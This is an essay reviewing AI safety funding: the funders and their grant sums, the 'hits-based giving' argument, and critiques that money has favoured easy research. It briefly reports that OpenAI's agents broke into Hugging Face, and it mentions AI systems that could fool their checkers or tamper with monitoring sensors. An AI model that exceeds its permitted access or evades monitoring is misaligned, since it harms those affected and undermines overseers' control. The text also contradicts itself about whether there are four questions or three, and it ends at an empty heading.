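# Has funding for AI safety research been well spent?

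## What was funded, by whom and how much

AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the harm that could follow if people lost control of them. Its best-known branch, alignment, aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) warns that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process". *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that methods that keep today's models under human oversight may not work on more capable ones.

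The companies that build AI do some of this research themselves. Since about 2015, much of the rest has depended on a handful of philanthropists. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment work, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the news outlet Transformer. Most of the nonprofits that do this work therefore turn to private donors, who very often have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The movement first focused largely on malaria nets and deworming, and now also counts a catastrophe caused by AI among its chief concerns. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is the largest of the donors it writes about.

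Grantmakers choose which projects a funder pays for. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that there were 30 to 60 of them in AI safety worldwide, who together directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year and would soon direct more than $1 billion. At $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. Grantmakers also look for founders and persuade them to start new organisations, so some end up judging projects they helped to invent.

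A large part of the money goes to field-building and policy work rather than research. Field-building means spending on training, recruitment and institutions. *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a call for applications, gives examples including mentorship programmes, events, groups and media. Published totals for "AI safety" disagree partly because a total can include all of this spending or only laboratory work.

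### The funders and how they choose

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, dominates AI safety funding. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India reported that by late 2025 the couple had given away more than $4 billion, the largest share to global health, and had roughly $20 billion left in Moskovitz's fortune and the foundation combined. Coefficient's staff recommend almost all of the couple's grants. Tuna, who chairs the organisation, picks causes by asking how many people a problem affects, how many others already work on it, and whether philanthropy could make progress.

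Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmakers find most grants through their own research, though they also take applications. One grantmaker investigates a proposal and recommends it, and a typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) presents this rule as part of an effort to move faster.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019. Outside recommenders rate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and software turns their ratings into proposed grants. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, has been a recommender three times. He wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that he had worked well over the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely on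 rules of thumb.

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and specialised in small grants of $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals and new projects. It is now closing, and its parent, EA Funds, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that has a full-time team and explicitly tolerates failure.

The Future of Life Institute, a Californian nonprofit, ran the field's first sizeable grant competition in 2015, mostly with money from Elon Musk, and asked outside experts to review the proposals. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, opened in February 2022 and collapsed with his exchange that November. Its staff made grants, and it also gave chosen individuals budgets to distribute, a practice known as regranting.

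### The sums from 2015 to 2026

Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, an entry in a machine-compiled database, lists a grant of $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy to the Future of Life Institute in August 2015. Forbes India gives $1 million for what appears to be the same gift. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, which is enough to change any total for those years substantially. Moskovitz also took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, but that was an investment and should not be counted as a grant. Grants for 2022 are harder to total because some of the money the FTX Future Fund promised never reached the intended recipients.

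Factors other than money sometimes limited grantmaking. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the programme for a year or two. He added that when his team tried to find out what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

By its own figures, Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. If the forecast holds, 2026 will account for about two thirds of the three-year total, and almost none of the work funded that year can have shown results yet. Most of the praise and blame so far therefore concerns the smaller, older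 part of the spending.

These figures combine research and field-building, and they appear to leave out policy. My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists three parts of Coefficient's main AI fund: technical research, governance and policy, and capacity building. A total for the whole fund should therefore be higher than a total for technical work and training. Yet Transformer, writing soon after the name change, counted just over $205 million since January 2024 for groups "navigating transformative AI", while Coefficient's commitments for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. The most likely explanation is that Transformer worked from published grants, which appear after a delay and leave some grants out. In mid-2026 *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, counted about $400 million in Coefficient's public listings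 for 2025 alone, probably including policy grants.

The same digest is the best available source on the other funders. Many of its figures are estimates from public statements, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Staff grantmakers, mainly one couple's money | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60m | $350m |
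| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's money, outside recommenders | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Funder of academic research | $10m | $20m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250m |

The Long-Term Future Fund gives about $3 million a year, less than it did in the past. Coefficient accounted for nearly three quarters of the giving recorded in the digest for 2025. Its share is expected to fall to a little over half in 2026, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing fast. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in shares of OpenAI, whose products the research is supposed to make safe.

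### The grants of 2026

The largest single grant went to Resolution, a nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving leads and that started in June 2026. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the $160 million into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and Coefficient is the only funder for now. Resolution intends to use AI systems to speed up theoretical work on alignment, and says it would also count finding out why alignment is hard as progress.

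For comparison, the full $160 million comes close to everything Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024.

Redwood Research, a technical laboratory known for work on controlling AI systems that might be acting against their users, is another large recipient. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, said it was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Coefficient announced the same month that it was giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years. The smaller figure may be one instalment of the larger, or an earlier award. Redwood also works with AI companies. OpenAI brought it in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

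Coefficient gave Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given over the previous four. It also gave Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, an initial $10 million for an institute that brings mathematicians into safety research, 12 days after they first spoke.

Coefficient Giving has also begun to seek founders for ambitious new safety organisations through *Project Tailwind* (2026). As quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, with more for exceptional teams. Coefficient says that it still turns down many good proposals and that its main constraint is staff time.

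Government funding is much smaller. The Alignment Project, which AISI set up, chose 60 projects for its first round and has £27 million in total from a coalition of partners, well under half of Resolution's unconditional money alone. OpenAI put $7.5 million into the same programme, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The companies' in-house spending on safety is quite possibly larger, but there seems to be no reliable public total. It is also hard to separate from other spending, because work that makes a model do what its user asks is both alignment research and product development.

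Figures are available for what the companies spend overall. Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to the company's filing (reported in The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). All the safety funders in the digest together expect to give less than $2 billion in 2026.

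### The money still to come

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money goes to the company, but its founders and staff can now begin to sell shares they already held, and those sales could fund philanthropy.

All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In early 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated these pledges at $37.8 billion, assuming that each founder held 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. The offer price in November valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, which would put the pledges above $100 billion if the stakes were unchanged, though new share issues have presumably reduced them. Anthropic has also contributed 5% of its stock to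 a public benefit fund, and thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* counts this contribution among the decisions that cost the company a good deal.

Little of this money will be available immediately. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before selling, and the co-founders up to 365, possibly until November 2027. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. No one has promised the money to AI safety in particular. Stan reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if both OpenAI and Anthropic go public.

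Funders are nonetheless planning around it. Coefficient gives the expected wave as a reason to spend faster now, since organisations need time to hire and grow before they can use more money well. EA Funds is also counting on the wave with its new fund. The obvious risk is that the money for checking on AI companies will rise and fall with the value of those companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how safety funding would fare if the leading firms lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI too. One commenter thought such a crash might not matter so much, because the research would be less urgent if AI had stalled.

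### Four questions in one

Whether the money was well spent breaks down into four questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

Whether the money was well spent depends on three questions. The first is whether the grants were reasonable given what grantmakers could have known when they decided (the ex ante view). A project that produced nothing may still have been sensible to try. The second is whether the grants were chosen fairly. A few dozen people made the decisions, many of them from one movement, so good proposals from outside may never have had a proper hearing. The third is what the grants changed. A useful paper counts for less if another funder would have paid for it or a company would have published it a few months later, and a grant can also do harm.

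Money spent on AI safety could have gone to global health instead. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that on 23 July 2026 Coefficient announced a gift to global health and development about as large as its expected AI safety spending for the whole year. According to Forbes India, each dollar of Coefficient's global health money has to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Grantmakers can check a malaria programme against that standard by estimating the years of healthy life it saves, but for an alignment paper they would have to estimate how much it lowered the chance of a disaster that has not happened.

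## The case that failed projects are the price of research

Defenders of AI safety funding can accept that it paid for many duds, meaning projects that produced nothing of lasting use for their stated aim, whether or not they were reasonable bets. They argue that anyone who funds attempts at rare, very large successes will also fund many duds, so a list of duds does not show that the grantmakers chose badly. To show that, a critic would also have to look at the successes and at each project's chances when the grantmakers decided.

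### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy adopted this view early. In *Hits-Based Giving* (2016), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky suggested that the best philanthropy might be a "hits business", in which funders back many projects that will probably fail because a few enormous successes should make up for the failures.

The argument starts from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he counted them as equally promising. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough.

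That is a claim about how much risk a funder should accept in a single grant, but readers can easily misremember it as a forecast for all grants. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a forum post proposing a study of the question, went further than Karnofsky did by describing a framework in which 90% of grants have no impact. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the organisation's current version of the essay, predicts that some grants will have no impact, many will do about as well as expected, and a few will account for a disproportionate share of the good.

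Equal expected value gives no reason to prefer the long shot. Karnofsky thought long shots would often do better than safer grants, and he based this partly on history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farm yields in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving perhaps a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, by Jonathan Eig's account, was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A fund with one such success and a great many similar projects that failed would still have done very well per dollar. Karnofsky admitted that he might be looking only at the successes, but replied that he had not picked his examples from a huge field of candidates. That helps a little, but it leaves out the number of failures per success, which the argument needs.

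He also thought that philanthropists were well placed to take such risks. They usually have less money than governments or investors, but they do not have to make a profit or persuade a wide public that each grant was sensible, and they can wait decades for a result. Venture capitalists similarly back many companies that fail for the sake of a few that grow enormously.

On this view, a funder who waits for strong evidence will mostly back ideas that others have already explored and paid for, because such evidence usually takes a long and well-funded effort to produce. The funder's own money will then change little. Karnofsky thought deferring to expert opinion would also steer a funder away from neglected work. He still wanted to know what experts believed, and he would have taken it as a bad sign if nobody with long experience of a subject agreed with him. When experts disagreed, he thought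 a funder could often learn enough to side with some of them.

Open Philanthropy would still apply the tests that Tuna uses to pick causes, consider the best and worst plausible results of a grant, and rely on people who knew the field deeply, rather than follow its enthusiasms. Even so, Karnofsky expected that outsiders would often see speculation, thin evidence and a closed circle of like-minded people, and he conceded that there was a real risk they would be right. He also did not expect to justify every grant fully in writing. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell for many years whether a funder of long shots is being careful.

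The current version of the policy is somewhat stricter. Coefficient Giving says it does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like, and that its grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts. It also suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which it gives as a practical reason to choose a safer grant in some cases.

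### Fifty grants at long odds

A simple calculation shows how often grants can fail while the funding as a whole remains worthwhile. Suppose a funder makes 50 grants of $1 million each. Each grant independently has a 4% chance of producing $100 million of value and otherwise produces nothing.

The expected value of one grant is 0.04 × $100 million, or $4 million, which is four times its cost. Together, the 50 grants cost $50 million and have an expected value of $200 million. The funder should expect 50 × 0.04 = 2 successes and 48 failures. A critic could compile a long, accurate list of failures even if the policy was a good one.

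This policy could also produce nothing. Each grant fails with probability 0.96, so the chance that all 50 fail, and the funder spends $50 million without a success, is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. There is a 27% chance of exactly one success, which would repay the whole outlay twice over, and a 60% chance of two or more.

However, a grant that produces more value than it costs can still be a poor choice. A funder also has to consider opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same money and people. If the funder could have bought $5 million of value for certain with each $1 million, the long shots were the worse choice, even if several of them happened to succeed. Karnofsky made this kind of comparison in his own example, where he ranked the risky grant equal to the safe one because both prevented 500 deaths in expectation.

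### What happened when a medical funder tolerated failure

The best evidence on whether tolerating failure is worthwhile comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit, chooses people instead of projects, urges them to take risks, typically supports them for five years and renews most of them at least once. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, pays for specific projects with defined results over about three to five years, and is much less forgiving at renewal.

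In 1980 Mario Capecchi applied to the NIH with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to target particular genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for techniques that grew out of it. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had not obtained strong data in time. We can't infer much from one success about other scientists who might have taken similar risks, so Azoulay and his co-authors looked for a larger comparison.

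The study compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The prize winners still depended on other grants, especially from the NIH. Removing people who had no close counterpart in the other group left 69 Howard Hughes scientists and 348 prize winners. The study then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists in traits such as earlier highly cited papers and previous NIH funding. Its preferred estimates compare how each group's output changed after the appointments, with data up to 2006.

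By those estimates, a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, the number among the most cited 5% of papers by 55%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. The gain was largest for the most cited papers, as one would expect if the scientists were attempting harder projects. They also moved further from their earlier subjects. The two groups' output stayed close for about three years and separated only after four or five.

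Azoulay and colleagues also counted flops, which they defined as papers that ranked lower in citations, allowing for their year, than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. Howard Hughes scientists published 35% more of them. The researchers treat this as a sign of greater risk-taking, and it is some evidence against the suspicion that the institute just picked rising stars. But total output rose by 39%, so the share of papers that flopped may hardly have changed. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different statistical methods. Still, the study gives stronger support to the claim that patient funding brings more big successes than to the claim that these successes come with a higher failure rate.

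There are other reasons to be careful in applying it to AI safety. Nobody assigned the scientists to funders at random, and the Howard Hughes panels may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. The institute also funded its scientists generously, and they published no more papers per dollar than the NIH's. That counts against the approach for a philanthropist with a fixed sum to spend, although a count of papers misses most of the value if a few great ones matter most. The institute chose people who had already shown exceptional promise, usually with an important paper of their own. Azoulay and his co-authors were unsure how easily the programme could grow, or at what cost.

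The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also limited how long it tolerated failure, ending 15.5% of appointments at the first review and about 28% of the remainder at the second. A scientist's odds of renewal depended on achievements during the second term, but not clearly on those during the first. Scientists who lost their appointments received two more years of funding while they looked for other money. An AI safety funder that copied this arrangement would forgive an unproductive first term but expect results by the end of the second.

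### The same argument inside AI safety

In May 2026 Dan Braun posted a note of thanks on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. Braun works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. He wished that the typical safety researcher would choose more ambitious problems, and he thought that jobs and funding pushed people towards less ambitious ones. He thanked people who had pursued ambitious directions that had failed or had not yet succeeded. He even included work that many others could see at the time was leading nowhere, unless it was likely to do active harm.

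That last part goes beyond hits-based giving. If many informed people predicted that a project would fail, either they were wrong or its expected value was low, and the researcher's courage does not change that. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that it was hard to know what he thought of Braun's post without examples of ambitious directions that Braun was glad, at least ex ante, people had pursued. He offered his own example, the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). But he could not think of an ambitious direction that he wanted the field to encourage more strongly, and he considered LessWrong's readers too credulous about new ones.

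Braun had planned a long list but gave it up because he felt uncomfortable including some people's work and leaving out others' without more analysis than he thought worthwhile. When pressed in the reply, he named some kinds of work that he thought had, or had once had, high expected value, including some mechanistic interpretability, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed agents) and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. He gave no probabilities, and he acknowledged that people disagree about the value of ambitious work relative to incremental work.

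He also said he had conflated researchers who give up money and recognition to do work they believe in, whether or not it is ambitious, with researchers who attack fundamental problems. He guessed that Byrnes could earn more than ten times as much at an AI company. A person can deserve thanks for that sacrifice whatever comes of the research, but whether a philanthropist should have funded the research is a separate question, which Braun did not claim to have settled. He called his post an expression of appreciation and said he was not sure that grantmakers could easily change the incentives he regretted.

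Other people in the thread were less sure that ambition deserved extra encouragement. One thought that trying to be ambitious often makes research worse, because people ignore interesting directions they do not yet know how to scale up. Another believed that ambitious work could get funding but had to meet a higher standard, and that this was reasonable. A third, who had long experience around grantmaking but had not sat in on these decisions, suspected that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate the most ambitious proposals. Those people tend to have strong opinions and favourite directions. If the suspicion is right, when a funder says a project had a 4% chance of success, very few people could have made that estimate and even fewer could check it.

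A blunter form of the defence appears in a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker in praise of field-building. The commenter called most current alignment work useless and added that "most work in any field is useless", so it would be surprising if alignment were different. This is a reasonable answer to someone who finds the failure rate scandalous in itself. It does not show that the money was well spent, because a field where 95% of the work is useless might transform medicine with the rest or produce only a few mildly interesting papers. The commenter was not defending the research budget either, and thought that additional technical alignment work was quite unlikely to make a big difference, with some neglected exceptions, and that most of the good came from helping people understand AI and its risks.

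### When the argument excuses failure

All of this depends on two invented numbers, the 4% and the $100 million. The example also assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently and that a failed grant does no damage. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the fifty-grant example | Expected net value from $50m of grants | Chance of no success |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200m | 13% |
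| The real chance of success is 0.5% | $25m | 78% |
| A success is worth $20m | $40m | 13% |
| Each dud does $4m of harm | $8m | 13% |
| There is a 50% chance that one mistake dooms all the grants, and otherwise each has an 8% chance | $200m | 51% |

If the real chance of success is 0.5%, the funder should expect to get back half of what it spends. It should also expect about 50 failed projects where the sound policy would have produced 48, a difference too small for anyone to tell the two policies apart by their failure rates. The defence therefore needs independent evidence for the higher chance of success, and the best evidence would be a comparison of past forecasts with results. Coefficient's essay describes the forecasting but does not report how the forecasts turned out.

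The essay lists several successes. In 2017 the organisation began to support David Baker's work on designing proteins with machine learning, and Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. The organisation was also the first major funder of the American movement for looser housing rules, which has since won changes to the law in California and New York. It paid for campaigns that led more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. The essay also lists disappointments, including technology against malaria that has not yet saved lives and pandemic legislation that mostly went unfunded. None of these examples comes from AI safety. They are fair evidence that the organisation can pick long shots in fields where people can see a protein work or a law pass, but much weaker evidence that it can do so where success would mean that a disaster never happened.

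The value of a success is even harder to estimate. If a breakthrough in alignment could be worth $10 billion, a $1 million grant breaks even if it has a one in 10,000 chance of producing one. Hardly anyone could distinguish that from a one in 100,000 chance by reading a proposal, yet at the lower odds the grant loses nine tenths of its cost on average. If the assumed value is large enough, almost any project seems worth funding. Karnofsky's advice to consider the best plausible case helps in comparing problems, but it makes this mistake easier unless the grantmaker is just as careful about the odds.

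The last row of the table shows a risk that is easy to miss in a list of separate grants. Fifty projects may all rest on one assumption, for example that a certain kind of theory will apply to the AI systems that companies actually build. The expected value in the table is unchanged, so a funder who cared only about that would be indifferent. But the chance of ending with nothing rises from about one in eight to one in two, and making more grants of the same kind can never bring it below one half. A funder can count on a few successes from trying many projects only if those projects can fail for different reasons.

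Supporters of the argument sometimes state this condition themselves. One forum user recommended "lots of uncorrelated research bets" that would probably fail but do no harm. Andrii Vasylenko, who quoted the advice, doubted that it suited alignment. He argued that trying many things works in fields with reasonably good feedback, where researchers can see whether any of them has succeeded. For alignment, he thought it better to identify the hard parts and then try to solve them. His objection probably goes too far, since people also disagree about which parts are hard, and backing several answers is a sensible response to that. But his point about feedback is a good one, because a funder cannot benefit from a success that nobody recognises. The Howard Hughes scientists could see within a few years whether an experiment had worked.

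Without a stated success rate, the argument can excuse any record. A defender can say after 50 failures, or after 500, that the success is still to come. The forum post that proposed counting successes was an attempt to find this rate. A funder could state it in advance by writing down how many successes it expects, by what year, and what would count as one. Even a modest prediction, such as two successes from 50 grants within ten years, could prove wrong, and a run of failures would begin to count against it.

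The defence also covers only grants that had a small chance of a large benefit. In reply to Braun, a Coefficient grantmaker could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year that counted as more ambitious safety research. There were probably others, and Coefficient wanted to make more. Of the $351 million Coefficient committed in 2025, its field-building team gave away more than $150 million, leaving roughly $200 million for technical work and security. The $40 million would be about a fifth of that, though the periods do not match exactly. Funders presumably chose much of the remaining work because it looked more likely to succeed, so they cannot explain its failures by saying that success was always unlikely.

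## The case that money followed easy problems

Defenders of hits-based giving see a failed project as a lost bet on something difficult. Some critics inside the field reply that many of the failed projects were never bets on difficult problems, because the way funders judged results drew researchers towards work they could finish, regardless of its value. Braun's complaint that jobs and funding discourage ambition is a mild version of this argument. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on alignment theory, made a much harsher version in "The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem", published on LessWrong in December 2024.

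Wentworth believed that most AI safety researchers had come to choose problems because they were easy, and neglected those most likely to determine whether humanity survives. He called this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. He did not try to prove the claim, because he thought it would take hundreds of pages to answer every research group's own account of why its work matters. Instead, he linked to earlier criticism and tried to explain how the field had got that way.

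### How selection could favour easy work

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each have a few months on a training programme or a short grant. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when it could fool the people checking. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. By the end, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, but she correctly sees that she is no closer to solving it and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

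In Wentworth's view, Bob has not advanced any problem that matters. But his output is easy to see, and hardly anyone can measure how much it improves humanity's chances. If funders keep renewing grants because of visible output, people like Bob will replace people like Alice in the field. This could happen even if every researcher were sincere and every funder wanted the hard problems solved.

Wentworth concedes that this process would favour easy work even if easy work were the right work, so a field full of tractable projects doesn't prove that money was wasted. But if he is right about the process, a grantee's steady output and renewed funding are weak evidence that the money did any good.

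Researchers may also turn away from a hard problem before a funder is involved. Wentworth's third character, Carol, realizes that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She spends a few seconds wondering whether people could do without reliable sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. Wentworth thinks she will find a justification afterwards, and another if someone refutes it. This part of his argument is weaker because he is guessing at other people's thoughts and can treat almost any disagreement as a sign of avoidance. One commenter doubted that this happens much, since people in the field win respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier, researchers had said almost openly that the real problems were too hard, that they had to eat and have friends, and that they would look for money for something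 vaguely related.

Some commenters also wrote directly about funding. One person thought that nearly all junior researchers spend too long turning out papers, and would have given up the habit sooner without short grants that required visible progress. A defender of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, wanted some of its scholars to get one or two years of unconditional funding so that they could explore without a six-month deadline. These few comments can't show how common the pressure is, but they describe it at the stage that matters for Wentworth's argument, when newcomers are deciding what to do next and have to think about their next application.

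### Companies in need of a safety strategy

Wentworth applies the same reasoning to AI companies. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy, perhaps for appearances or because he is sincerely worried. Sam meets two safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. The names clearly refer to Sam Altman of OpenAI and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known theorists. Eliezer's account implies that alignment is very hard and that racing is out of the question. Paul's could be read, with some effort, as allowing a race in certain circumstances. Sam adopts Paul's account, and the version that spreads through the company is friendlier to racing than anything Paul believes.

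In this case the company selects among ideas, whereas the funder selected among people. The company can choose the sincere expert whose advice would cost it least to follow, so nobody has to bribe an expert or ask one to change his mind. Wentworth offers no records of how any real company made such a choice, so his story shows only how it could happen. If it did happen, philanthropists could easily have reinforced it by paying to train people for the kind of research the companies favour. One commenter claimed that BlueDot, which runs a standard introductory course, had dropped its module on agent foundations and now mostly prepared people for the kind of experimental work that the companies' own alignment teams do.

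### What Open Philanthropy paid for in 2024

Two months before Wentworth's post, a forum user spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's published grants for technical safety. The 2024 grants totaled $28 million. About $19 million of that, or 68%, went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. The other $9 million went to everything else, including interpretability, robustness and theory. Excluding evaluations, the total had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

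The same user separated research meant to make systems safer today from "investment" that might help later, such as training, forecasting and evaluations. Most of the money went to investment, and very little went directly to making sure that systems are aligned, controllable or safely built. The user feared that the field would know exactly how and when dangerous systems emerge but have no way to prevent them.

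The count was rough. Its compiler classified most grants by name alone and expected mistakes. Someone from Open Philanthropy replied that the year had two months left and that approved grants took time to appear on the website, so the figure was too low to compare with 2022 or 2023. Jake Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, later put the technical safety team's 2024 grants at $40 million, $12 million more than the count. Assuming the two totals cover the same kinds of grant, evaluations received between 48% of the money (if none of the extra $12 million went to them) and 78% (if all of it did).

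Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of technical field-building from a separate capacity-building budget. Including those grants would lower the share that went to evaluations and raise the share that went to investment, but the complaint that little money went directly to making systems safe would still stand.

In its reply, Open Philanthropy also defended evaluations on their merits, arguing that people may put more effort into safeguards, especially ones that cost money, when they see what a model can do and how fast models are improving. That is a reasonable theory, although it depends on somebody acting on the results. Open Philanthropy added that many of the year's evaluation grants had come from a public call for that kind of work. This fits Wentworth's story imperfectly, because Open Philanthropy had decided in advance that it wanted benchmarks, and researchers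 supplied them.

The technical programme has grown much larger since then. Mendel expected it to exceed $140 million in 2025, but he did not divide the total by type of research. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* sorted about $34 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, and found that 86% went to AI, but it did not separate evaluations from other research either. The closest thing to an update is a list of about $40 million of ambitious research that a Coefficient grantmaker gave in reply to Braun, and the grantmaker decided what counted as ambitious. If that list is fair, Coefficient spent as much on ambitious projects in the year to May 2026 as it had on all technical safety research in 2024.

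### Whether tractable work is wasted

Wentworth's example depends on Alice "correctly" seeing that she has no way into her problem, and on Bob's work being irrelevant. One critic thought this was massively overconfident about both research topics. The known theoretical objections show that certain simple solutions would fail in the worst case, but they do not rule out a combination of partial solutions. If Alice leaves after three months, she may have given up at the first obstacle.

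Another critic compared alignment with the study of language by computer, where neural networks turned out to be a large part of the answer after specialists had dismissed them for years as shallow pattern-matchers that missed the essence of language. Work that looks superficial, the critic argued, can be the beginning of a solution. Wentworth accepted that progress need not look like a direct attack on the hardest part, and that most work in any field is poor, but he objected that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. He proposed asking whether a project would still be useful once researchers had solved the rest of the problem and changed much else along the way. The critic replied that popularity had been a bad guide in AI generally, since many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed a paper on scaling that later proved fundamental.

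Both of them thought interpretability might pass the test. Wentworth considered 90% of interpretability work poor, but said the field might plausibly be on course to deal with alignment's core problems through interpretability if it had about ten times as much time as the world seemed to have. So his charge does not cover all work that produces quick results, and a grantmaker could not apply it just by funding theory instead of experiments.

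Theorists also disagree about which problems are hard. Christiano once published 27 points of disagreement with Yudkowsky, and a critic who cited this guessed that researchers who clung to doomed theories had historically done as much damage as those who chose easy problems. A funder who wanted to pay only for work on hard problems would have to decide whose judgment to trust. If very powerful AI is five years away or less, companies are also unlikely to adopt an entirely new approach in time, and modest improvements to present methods may be the only research that anyone uses.

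Defenders of easy projects also value them as training. A newcomer who spends a few months at MATS on something of little use still meets experienced people, hears the arguments for different kinds of research, and can change direction later. A sceptic answered that such projects use up energy and hope, and leave people among colleagues who expect them to keep doing similar work. Evidence about what MATS scholars did several years later would help decide between these views, but neither side offered any.

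Wentworth mainly blamed recruitment. He thought effective altruism's student clubs had supplied the field with fairly typical science undergraduates, when the hard problems needed people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. Figures from MATS are evidence against the claim about student clubs. Over its last four or so programmes, only about 20% of scholars were undergraduates and about half were working professionals, and student groups ranked well down the list of places where applicants had heard of MATS. The figures cover only MATS and do not show whether its scholars had the background he wanted.

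### Too few projects or too few grantmakers

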